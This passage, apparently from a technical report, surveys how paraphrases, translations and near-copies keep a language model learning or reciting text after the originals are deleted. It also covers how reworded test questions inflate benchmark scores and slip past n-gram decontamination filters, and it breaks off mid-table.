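Deleting the first version removes ξ₁ entirely but only one of the m copies of δ_z. With ten versions, 90% of the total push towards the meaning remains. Deletion is therefore much better at removing a particular wording than a fact. This is consistent with the finding that verbatim recall depends mostly on shared tokens.

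The model also gives an estimate of how well the remaining versions prepare a model to predict the deleted text. Count the improvement from one training step on that text as 1. A step on any other version then gives an average improvement of ρ. All m versions together give 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and after the deletion (m − 1)ρ remains. The share that survives is

(m − 1)ρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

| Versions before deletion | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
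|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 33% | 47% |
| 10 | 47% | 82% | 89% |
| 50 | 83% | 96% | 98% |

Both ways of counting treat every gradient as if the model's parameters stayed fixed. In training, a model that has already learned the reason for the closure from nine reports has little left to learn from the tenth, so deleting one may have less effect than the table suggests. But if a model needs more than one exposure to learn a rare fact and the corpus has only two, deleting one might be enough to prevent the model from learning it.

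The model also covers only texts that share a meaning, so it can't explain how behavioural traits sometimes pass through text that has no apparent connection to them.

### Semantic collisions in large corpora

How often a deleted text has such substitutes depends on the corpus. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million FineWeb-Edu documents with EmbeddingGemma-300m, a small Google model. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured the cosine similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour in the same sample.

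Nearest neighbours get closer as any collection grows, because the space fills up. If N embeddings were spread evenly in d dimensions, the average gap between nearest neighbours, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d). With d = 20, ten times as many documents would narrow the gap by about a fifth. Smaller samples from a corpus that had already been deduplicated followed a power law of this kind, but in samples of more than ten million documents the gap shrank much faster than the law predicted. Kazdan and colleagues call these close matches semantic collisions.

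The researchers repeated the search on Recycling-the-Web, a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, and the departure from the power law began at about a tenth of the size. This matters for removal because developers increasingly add synthetic text to their training data. If a model rewrites web pages for a corpus before anyone asks for the Arden report's deletion, reworded versions of the report may remain after the original is deleted.

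However, the search does not count paraphrases, and the tests behind *CuraWeb* showed that very close embeddings often belong to documents that are not duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues also acknowledge that their embedding model represents texts imperfectly. Their result is good evidence that large corpora are more crowded than small samples suggest, but it can't show how many of the neighbours would teach a model the same fact.

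A further experiment tested how redundancy affects training. The team trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of between 100,000 and 100 million, so a small pool meant many repeats. The smallest models did about as well with a limited pool as with practically unlimited data, but larger models did worse, and the gap grew with model size. A developer who extrapolated from small test runs would therefore have expected a better large model than the pool could produce.

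The study's main limitation is that these runs used exact repeats as a stand-in for semantic ones. The team could not afford to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, and it describes exact repetition as a worst case. Identical copies have identical gradients in a model of any size, so the runs cannot show that the penalty grew because larger models were more sensitive to meaning. The larger models were also trained on more documents from the same pool, which meant more repeats. The evidence that translations act like duplicates comes from the gradient comparison. Kazdan and colleagues did not delete originals and test what a model learned from their translations.

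### Leave-one-out influence under redundancy

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove for a simplified learner that an example with even one equivalent variant has zero leave-one-out influence. Their training examples fall into groups, and the learner can learn everything a group contains from any one of its members. If every group has at least two members, removing any single example therefore changes nothing.

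Suppose ten interchangeable Arden reports form one such group, and learning the reason for the closure has a value of 1. Each report has a leave-one-out value of 0, but deleting all ten removes the full value of 1. Another measure, the Shapley value, is each example's average contribution when the examples are added in random order. It is 0.1 for each report, since each has a one-in-ten chance of being added first.

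Bai and Zhi describe their assumptions as idealizations. Real paraphrases are not interchangeable, and a model may need to read a fact more than once to learn it. But a small trained network in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) behaved the same way. Removing a point from any cluster with several members left the network's decisions unchanged, and only a point alone in its cluster had an influence above zero.

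The effect is weaker but measurable in language models. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million news articles. For each article, they compared how accurately models trained with and without it predicted its tokens. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate, the difference in accuracy tended to be smaller for articles with more near-duplicates (a correlation of −0.39).

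Each model in the experiment was trained on a random quarter of the data. If an article has nine near-duplicates, the probability that a model trained without the article still saw at least one of them is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. Nearly all the models that supposedly lacked the article were therefore trained on another version of it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a training article helped the models predict a different article, one outside the training data. Four of their examples show the effect falling as the texts diverge:

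| The two articles | Gain in accuracy on the training article | Gain on the other article |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text at two web addresses | 37.8 points | 37.8 points |
| Almost the same report on two websites | 16.5 points | 12.1 points |
| The same hockey game in slightly different words | 14.4 points | 6.7 points |
| The same turkey recall, one report far more detailed | 20.9 points | 3.6 points |

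These models had only about 112 million parameters, and high text overlap usually explained the strong effects. Zhang and colleagues predicted that more capable models would show strong influence even between documents that shared meaning but no wording. The gradients that Kazdan and colleagues measured give some support to this prediction.

A leave-one-out score near zero can therefore mean either that the model learned nothing from a document or that it learned the same thing from several others. A developer who deleted the highest-scoring documents would tend to keep the most widely repeated content. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would have to find every document with the same content, remove them all, and retrain the model.

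### Differential privacy and groups of related records

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. A training procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ.

The inequality has the same form as the formal definition of unlearning, so if ε and δ are small enough, a model meets the retraining standard for any single record before anyone deletes it. (This ε is unrelated to the one in "ε-effective duplicates".)

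The guarantee weakens for groups of related records. When δ is zero, removing one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε. Removing k records can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε), so a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for the group. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7 for one record and about 485 million for 20 reports of the Arden closure. An outcome with a probability of one in a billion without the reports could have a probability of almost one half with them. This is only an upper limit, but a limit so high offers no practical protection. When δ is above zero, it also grows with the size of the group.

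To guarantee ε = 1 for all 20 reports together, a developer would need ε = 0.05 for each one. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) uses this rule to protect people who contribute several sentences to a corpus. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) instead protects each user's whole history, since one person may type the same sensitive phrase many times. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) ranks the choice of what counts as one record among the most important decisions in private training.

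Grouping by author works when one person's secrets appear only in that person's writing. But twenty news sites may report the Arden closure, and friends and relatives may mention a private person's illness in their messages. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that withholding any particular unit of text therefore cannot guarantee privacy. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) concludes that deduplication is still necessary under differential privacy, because near-duplicates can have a large combined effect. It also says that finding texts with similar meanings but different words is a challenging open problem.

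Google's VaultGemma, for example, is a model with one billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. According to the technical report, also called *VaultGemma* (2025), the training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counted as a separate record. For seven sequences, the limit on ε rises from 2 to 14, and e^ε from about 7 to about 1.2 million.

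The VaultGemma report's test found no memorization in roughly a million samples drawn evenly across the training sources. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. The Pile is not VaultGemma's own training data, so we don't know how often the model saw each passage, but a privacy guarantee that covers only single sequences would allow this result.

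## Verbatim recall after exact copies are removed

Deleting every exact copy of a newspaper's report on the Arden bridge from the training data may not stop a model from reciting it. In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, models still recited about 40% of the deleted passages, mostly because near-copies had stayed in the corpus.

### Deleting memorized passages and training again

The researchers trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model, with 304 million parameters, completed 76,648 passages, and the largest, with 2.8 billion, completed 175,813.

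Liu and colleagues then deleted the passages and trained new models on what was left. They tried four filters. The mildest deleted only exact 50-token matches. The others deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any memorized passage. These are the results for a model with 1.6 billion parameters:

| What the filter deleted | Passages the new model still completed | Share of the corpus left |
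|---|---|---|
| Exact 50-token matches | 40.1% | 99.95% |
| Stretches sharing a run of 20 tokens | 8.0% | 99.4% |
| Stretches sharing a run of 10 tokens | 2.6% | 98.4% |
| Stretches sharing a run of 5 tokens | 1.1% | 69% |

Shortening the match length from 10 tokens to 5 prevented only another 1.5% of the completions but removed 29% of the corpus, because unrelated texts share many five-token phrases.

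The share of memorized passages that a model could still complete after exact deletion changed little with model size, from 48% for the smallest model to 41% for the largest. But larger models had memorized more to begin with, so the number of passages still completed almost doubled, from about 37,000 to about 72,000.

Liu and colleagues randomly picked a few of the texts the model still recalled verbatim and searched the corpus for texts within 20 token edits of each. They found near-copies of every one. One recalled text was a page quoting the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The exact filter had not removed other pages that quoted the same amendment with an ellipsis, or with different punctuation and capitals. Many of the recalled texts came from templates, such as pages about the history of a surname or citations for study guides, where only a name or a date differs from one page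 to the next.

Under the stricter filters, the texts that the new models still reproduced were increasingly predictable patterns, such as the alphabet in the index of a glossary, the ten times table, or a list of consecutive dates. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had done anything more creative than copy from similar text or continue a pattern. A model can continue "10 x 3 = 30" correctly without having seen a particular page. The 1% left after the strictest filter is therefore weak evidence of a leak, and the 40% left after exact deletion is much stronger.

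Whether that 40% had ever left the training data depends partly on how we define training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that near-duplicates of training text should count as training text, since the model has seen the content. Under its definition, a passage can't serve as an example of unseen text if the training data contains any sequence of the same length within a chosen distance of it, measured for example in token edits. By this definition, the exact filter deleted many strings but left the passages in the training data, although the deletion succeeded completely by the retraining standard.

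The 40% may also understate the effect of near-copies. The set of passages that a model can complete varies during training, so a retrained model would probably fail on some passages even if nothing had been deleted. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with 1,000 memorized passages and OLMo-2-1B, an open model, and tracks this variation between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training.

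### How many exact copies a near-copy is worth

Liu and colleagues showed that near-copies can replace an original, but not how much each one contributes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They used the language model Llama-2 7B to write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and planted half of them in 100 public-domain books. Each planted passage went into one book ten times, once in its original form and nine times in altered versions. The researchers then trained finished models further on a single pass through the books, which came to 8.8 million tokens.

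A membership inference test then scored all 200 original passages. The main version compares how well the trained model predicts a passage with how well Llama-2 predicts it. The researchers summarized the scores as an AUC, the probability that a planted passage looks more like training data than an unplanted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For EleutherAI's GPT-Neo 1.3B, the AUC was 0.96 with ten exact copies and 0.61 with one.

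AUC depends heavily on the model and on how fast it learns, so Shilov and colleagues converted it into a number of exact copies. They trained the same model on the same books with one exact copy of each passage, then with two, and so on up to ten, and recorded the AUC each time. From that curve they read off ν, the number of exact copies that would give the same AUC as the original plus its altered versions. The exact-duplicate equivalent of one altered version is

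ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of versions planted, here ten. Both subtractions leave out the one original that is always present. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced in each altered version, the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies. The nine altered versions had therefore done the work of 5.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60. A value of 1 means that an altered version counts as much as an exact copy, and 0 means that it adds nothing.

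Shilov and colleagues get ρ from a test on finished models. It measures how much an altered text helps a model memorize one exact sequence, whatever the reason. Kazdan and colleagues used the same letter for a different quantity, the share of a gradient that comes from a text's meaning.

The researchers tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which have between 1 and 3 billion parameters. ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 when 10% of the tokens were replaced by plausible alternatives, and was still between 0.13 and 0.19 when half were replaced. Two versions with 10% of their tokens changed therefore increase memorization more than one extra exact copy does. The values hardly depended on the membership test or on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

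Other alterations to the passages gave these results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Alteration | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between runs of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between runs of 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| One random token inserted between every two tokens | 0.21 |
| 20 tokens removed at regular intervals | 0.38 |
| Runs of 10 tokens shuffled until half of all token pairs are in reverse order | 0.44 |

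For comparison, Shilov and colleagues scattered the pieces of each passage across the training data, so that two of them were unlikely to appear together. Runs of 20 tokens then gave a ρ of 0.48, and runs of 10 gave 0.31. Both values are well below those for the same pieces kept in one place, even when the pieces were out of order or had noise between them. The models had evidently learned both the pieces and how they belonged together, which Shilov and colleagues call "mosaic memory". They suggest that attention, which weighs earlier tokens when a model predicts the next one, may learn to skip the inserted noise, but they did not test this explanation.

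Order still matters a great deal. Shuffling that reversed only 10% of token pairs reduced ρ to about 0.53.

These results explain how a filter can miss text that a model learns from. Suppose a website copies 100 tokens of the Arden report and changes every tenth one. No unchanged run is longer than nine tokens, so neither a 13-gram rule nor a search for 50-token repeats would find the copy. But it would probably still contribute more than half as much to verbatim recall as an exact copy.

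A membership test can detect traces of a memorized passage that the model would never recite. Shilov and colleagues therefore also prompted models with the first 50 tokens of each planted passage and compared the output with the actual continuation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared phrases.

| Training data for each passage | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| One exact copy | 0.06 | 0.06 |
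| One exact copy and nine versions with 10% of tokens replaced | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The altered versions gave a little under half the improvement that nine more exact copies gave. Perfect recitation was rare even after ten exact copies, when the smaller model completed only 4 of the 100 passages exactly and the larger one 5. The experiment is therefore better evidence that near-copies add to memorization than that they lead to full recitation, which the retraining experiment tests more directly.

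### Why paraphrases contribute less than random edits

Shilov and colleagues found that meaning mattered less than they expected. When they replaced 10 tokens with random words instead of plausible ones, which often made the passage nonsensical, ρ fell only from 0.65 to 0.54. Replacing 15 tokens with plausible words lowered it slightly more, to 0.52. The pattern was similar when the planted passages were close to gibberish from the start.

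The researchers then had three language models paraphrase each passage in nine ways. The table compares the paraphrases with versions in which random words replaced some tokens. The last column gives the average number of four-token runs that a version shared with the original, out of a possible 97.

| Altered versions | ρ | Shared four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 8 |
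| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 29 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 | 53 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 | 42 |
| 25 tokens replaced at random | 0.29 | 33 |

A version of a text with 15% of its tokens replaced at random helped a model memorize the original more than any of the paraphrases did, even though the random words distorted its meaning. The paraphrases that helped most also kept the most of the original wording. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory is mostly syntactic, meaning it depends on particular tokens appearing together.

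They do not rule out a contribution from meaning. The GPT-4o paraphrases had a higher ρ than the versions with 25 random replacements, even though they shared fewer four-token runs with the originals. Meaning could explain the difference, but so could the uneven quality of the paraphrases, which varied widely in how much text they shared with the originals and probably included some near-copies.

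Text with a few tokens changed can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies, but even the best paraphrases contributed only a third as much. Ntumba (2026) blurs this distinction in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, a news article from Imperial College London, where the researchers work, by writing that modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. Ntumba gives the example of colleagues on a confidential project who ask a chatbot to improve an email, rewrite some slides and draft talking points. If a developer trained on those prompts, any sentences they had in common could reinforce one another. The study gives much less reason to expect a model to recite wording that appeared in only one of them.

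### Evidence from larger models

Shilov and colleagues warn that their models were small, and that they trained existing models further instead of training new ones from scratch. Either choice could have made meaning look less important than it is. Gradient comparisons by Kazdan and colleagues support the concern about size, because translations and edited texts resembled their originals only in more capable models. Paraphrases may not register as the same content in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

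The two findings could also both hold in a large model, because they concern different effects. The membership test measures whether a model has become better at predicting 100 particular tokens in order, while similar gradients may mean only that two texts teach the same facts.

No one has repeated the planted-passage experiment on much larger models. Within the GPT-Neo family, Shilov and colleagues found similar ρ values for replaced tokens in the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter models and slightly higher ones in the 125-million-parameter model. That range is too narrow to show what happens in models many times larger, and the comparison did not include paraphrases.

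Some evidence suggests that a model's size affects how much it learns from paraphrases. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compares training repeatedly on the same source text with training on paraphrases of it. Repeating the source helped for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and its performance dropped sharply. With paraphrases, the model kept improving for about 40 exposures. But paraphrases had this advantage only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and at 1 billion they slightly hurt performance. The advantage also nearly vanished when each training step included a lot of unrelated text, which also prevents overfitting. The study measured learning, not recitation, so it does not contradict Shilov and colleagues, but it suggests that their models were too small to benefit much from paraphrases.

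*Hubble* (2025) introduces open models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, that allow memory for wording and memory for facts to be examined separately. Its developers trained the models from scratch on a large web corpus in which they had planted test material. To test memory for wording, they planted one sentence from each pair of sentences with the same meaning, then checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. Models began to assign the planted sentence a higher probability after as few as four copies. Models can therefore memorise particular wording during their initial training, not only when they are trained further.

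For facts, Wei, Godbole and colleagues, who built the suite, planted biographies of invented people. Each gave details such as a birthplace, a university, an occupation and an email address. In the main models, repeats of a biography were exact copies, up to 256 of them. In two further models, every repeat was a different paraphrase. The researchers then tested how well someone could extract the personal details:

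- In the easiest test, the questioner already knew everything about a person except one detail, and the model had to pick that detail from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies was right 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases 89%.
- When the questioner knew only the name, the order reversed. For biographies with many repeats, the larger model trained on paraphrases identified details more accurately than the one trained on exact copies.
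- The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not write out the details when prompted for them.

A model trained on identical copies of a biography may learn each detail mainly as the continuation of one fixed text. Varied wording forces it to connect the detail with the person, which Wei and colleagues describe as a stronger semantic memory. Deleting the exact copies and leaving the paraphrases could therefore make some of the biography's contents easier to extract.

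However, these paraphrases kept every biographical detail letter for letter, because the researchers used an automatic check to reject any that didn't. A person's email address therefore appeared in the same form in every version. A developer searching for copies of the whole biography might miss most of them, but a search for the email address would find them all. For names, addresses and identification numbers, searching for the short string is likely to work much better than searching for the surrounding document.

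The same two models were also trained on paraphrased questions and answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, but they still scored no better than chance on the original questions.

In *SIGIL*, Weinberg (2026) proposes using the persistence of meaning to catch developers who train on text without permission. Before publishing a document, its owner would plant an inconspicuous marker in it, such as a rare word, an unusual phrase or a distinctive claim about the subject. Asking a model about the marker would later show whether it had trained on the document. Weinberg reports an AUC of 0.902 for detecting such training, and 0.864 after all of the text has been paraphrased.

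Weinberg's figures come from a simulation, not from a trained language model. The simulation drew the models' responses from bell curves, with the effect of each type of marker set in advance from earlier research, and 31% of the markers survived full paraphrasing. This shows that the statistical test could work if real models behaved as the simulation assumes, but it is not evidence that they do. Weinberg names tests on real models as the main task for future work. The biographies in the Hubble suite are better evidence that a distinctive fact can survive rewording, at least when its key terms stay the same.

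### Near-copies in a deduplicated corpus

Near-copies matter more the more common they are. Shilov and colleagues looked for them in SlimPajama, a public training corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had deduplicated it by removing documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 on 13-grams, which cut the original collection by almost half. Because that method compares whole documents, more than 700,000 sequences of 100 tokens still appeared at least 1,000 times.

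The researchers picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each. Comparing these with every position in the corpus would have taken too long, so they searched a random 5% and scaled up the counts. They estimated that each sequence had an average of 3,000 fuzzy duplicates within 10 token edits, in addition to the exact copies. The estimate rose to about 4,000 within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50.

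Some of these near-copies were excerpts from books or versions of a software licence with small formatting differences. Others came from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow one template and change only the name and a few details.

The researchers planted some real near-copies in the books and repeated the membership test with GPT-Neo to check that they behave like artificial ones. They found a ρ of 0.71 for texts within 10 edits of the original, 0.67 for 21 to 30 edits, and 0.32 for 41 to 50. If each of the 4,000 closest near-copies counted for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, together they would equal at least 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 actual ones. That calculation assumes the values still apply with thousands of versions, but the experiments never used more than ten.

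Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens, a common next step, would catch many of the closest near-copies. But the researchers estimate that about 2,500 near-copies per sequence would remain within 20 edits, and about 6,000 within 30. Two edits can be enough for a near-copy to escape the filter, for example if they change the 34th and 67th tokens of a 100-token passage. Lowering the limit to 20 tokens would catch more, but it would still miss thousands of weaker near-copies and would delete more text worth keeping.

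Shilov and colleagues chose these sequences because they were heavily repeated, and do not expect a random passage to have many near-copies. If hundreds of local news sites each trimmed an agency report on the Arden closure slightly, the report would be at risk of verbatim recall. A private letter that someone posted once would probably have no near-copies. The researchers did not test whether a model trained on SlimPajama reproduces the 100 sequences.

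Near-copies like these escape filters by accident, but people can also design training data to evade a filter. Liu and colleagues showed that a model can reproduce a text even when its training data shares no n-gram of the tested length with that text, and that larger models generally do so more readily. A developer's statement that a corpus has no n-gram overlap with a protected text or a test is therefore weak evidence if the developer has a reason to hide the overlap.

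Some developers try to prevent recitation during training instead of finding and deleting every copy. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, describes using a method called Goldfish Loss. It leaves selected tokens out of the loss, so the model is not directly trained to predict them and tends to diverge from the original text when reproducing it. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones to leave out. The method therefore leaves out the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage, so repeating the passage does not directly train the model to predict them.

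The method reduced recitation overall, but it is less effective when the training data contains near-copies. Changing one token in the Arden report changes the hash for each of the next 50 positions, so the edited copy has different gaps there. A model that trains on both versions can learn from one what the other leaves out. The Apertus report calls this a key limitation of the method.

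## Reworded test questions in training data

A model that has learned to solve a reworded version of a test question may answer the original correctly without being able to recite it, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new problems. Researchers can measure test scores before and after training, so they know more about this kind of leak than about most others.

Developers still rely mainly on shared runs of words to find test material. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a recent family of open models, describes a search of the training data for 8-grams from 208 tests. The developers then deleted the matching documents for the 18 tests whose results they report. The highest match rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. But the developers acknowledge that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, so the low rate is weak evidence that the data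 is clean.

### Training on rephrased tests

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that training on reworded test questions can have a large effect on scores on the original questions. They had a language model rewrite every question in a test, checked each new version with a standard matching method, and tried again if the method flagged it. They then fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and, for programming, the related CodeLlama on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals.

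| Test | Score before | Score after training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, then a leading model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Training on translated test data also raised scores. A model trained on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions scored 80.9% on the English originals, and training on HumanEval solutions written in C raised the Python score from 36.0% to 48.2%.

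Yang and colleagues trained their MMLU models on the reworded test 16 times, which is an extreme amount of exposure. The Hubble models, which were trained on paraphrased MMLU questions mixed into ordinary web text, scored at chance on the original questions. Yang and colleagues showed that rewording a test does not make it safe to train on, but we can't use their scores to estimate how much an ordinary corpus inflates results.

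To find reworded questions, Yang and colleagues used embeddings to select the training items closest to each test question, then asked GPT-4 whether each pair matched. On three MMLU subjects, 10-gram matching found none of the reworded questions, while the two-step method scored at least 0.94 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also found rewordings that nobody had planted. CodeAlpaca, which has 20,000 programming examples written by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. In the MATH dataset, one test question asks how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 11, and a training question asks how many are divisible by 11.

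Some developers now use a similar method. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a computer's command line, describes using similarity scores only to choose which pairs of tasks to check. A language model then reads both task descriptions in full and labels the pair clean, contaminated or uncertain.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for the effect in models not deliberately trained on a test. They searched two training corpora, the Pile and the Stack, for programs similar to the reference solutions to HumanEval and to MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They compared program structure as well as characters, so renaming variables did not hide a match. The Stack's developers had already removed string matches with both tests, but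 the search still found perfect matches for 20.8% of the MBPP solutions and 18.9% of the HumanEval ones. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the tenth with the closest matches and 22% of those in the tenth with the most distant matches.

Programs that appear often in a corpus may be easy to write. To check this, Riddell and colleagues looked at models trained on the Pile, which contains far fewer of the MBPP solutions than StarCoderBase's training data. These models generally did worse on the problems whose solutions StarCoderBase was trained on than on the others, so those problems were probably not easier. The check is less useful for HumanEval because the two corpora contain many of the same solutions.

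### Searching the Olmo 3 training data

The most extensive search so far is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish all its training data. The search covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data for three later stages of training, about 350 million passages per test question. It had four steps:

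1. A program computed an embedding for every passage and test question.
2. For each question, the program ranked the passages by cosine similarity and kept the top 0.1%.
3. From these, the researchers took either the 100 closest passages in each dataset or a random sample of 100.
4. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each passage set the same task as the test question, or a harder task whose solution would also solve it.

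The researchers also labelled some pairs by hand to check the judge.

They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for 100% of those in MBPP. When they counted only the closest passage to each problem, the figures were 28% and 90%. Even among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60–85% were duplicates.

For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a string of 0s and 1s. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any unbroken run in a list of whole numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second. In 110001, the best run is 000, with a sum of 3. The two descriptions share little wording, but a model that can solve the second problem only has to make this substitution to solve the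 first.

Many of the matches are of this kind. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by how the two problems were related:

| Relation of the training item to the test question | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
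| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

If only restatements and translations counted as duplicates, 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs would qualify. The share of test questions with at least one duplicate would also fall, at least for CodeForces.

The judge's errors affect the two tests differently. In repeated trials on hand-labelled CodeForces pairs, it never marked an unrelated pair as a duplicate, but it missed 30% of the pairs in which the training problem fully covered the test problem. The CodeForces figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least under the researchers' definition of a duplicate.

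For MBPP, the judge labeled unrelated pairs as duplicates 4.5% of the time. If such errors were independent, comparing a question with 100 unrelated passages would produce at least one false duplicate about 99% of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). A further check on selected matches may have caught some errors, but the 100% figure is still weak evidence by itself. The 90% figure for the single closest passage is much stronger evidence because each question has only one chance of a false match.

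The search also found exact copies. Olmo 3's developers report results on ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 logic puzzles. At least 49.5% of those puzzles appeared word for word in the data for the model's final training stage, reinforcement learning. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles probably caused the increase, although nobody has repeated the stage without them.

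### How much the published filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the decontamination methods that developers have described for nine models or model families. Almost all of the methods look for shared text. Developers matched 10-grams for DeepSeek-R1, 13-grams for Olmo 3, and 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5. Google mentions a semantic method for Gemini 2.5 but does not describe it.

The researchers then ran published methods on the confirmed duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. The difference makes sense because near-verbatim copies are much more common among the CodeForces pairs.

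These percentages probably understate what the methods would catch in raw web data, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the corpus and removed many of the easy matches. But the figures show that running the other developers' filters on the same corpus would have removed very little more. Looser rules would catch more, though *What Should We Remove?* (2026), an audit of removal rules for mathematics training data, concludes that removing more is not necessarily better.

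Some recent models appear to have trained on exact copies of whole tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models without later fine-tuning) a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Across runs, it reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, and in one case copied a spelling mistake.

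The researchers then counted every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. Some of these deductions may be unfair, because a model that can recite a question might also be able to solve it. But the method ignores paraphrases, so a model trained only on a reworded test would lose no points.

### Training on duplicates of half a test

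To find out how duplicates affect a test score, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on duplicates of half the test's questions, then tested it on both halves. Any gain on the half not used for training had to come from training on other questions. As a control, they also gave the model a different test of a related skill.

The researchers made the semantic duplicates differently for each test. MuSR tests reasoning about long stories, and the study used only its 250 murder mysteries. A program builds each mystery from a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. The researchers generated a new story from the same tree, which changed the text but kept the reasoning. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, reordered the clues or swapped one category for another, such as shapes for colours. For MBPP, they paraphrased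 the exercises and had a model write new Python solutions, which had to pass the original checks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for the training examples.

Each pair in the table gives accuracy first on the half with duplicates in the training data, then on the other half. The semantic duplicates are regenerated stories for MuSR and paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
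|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
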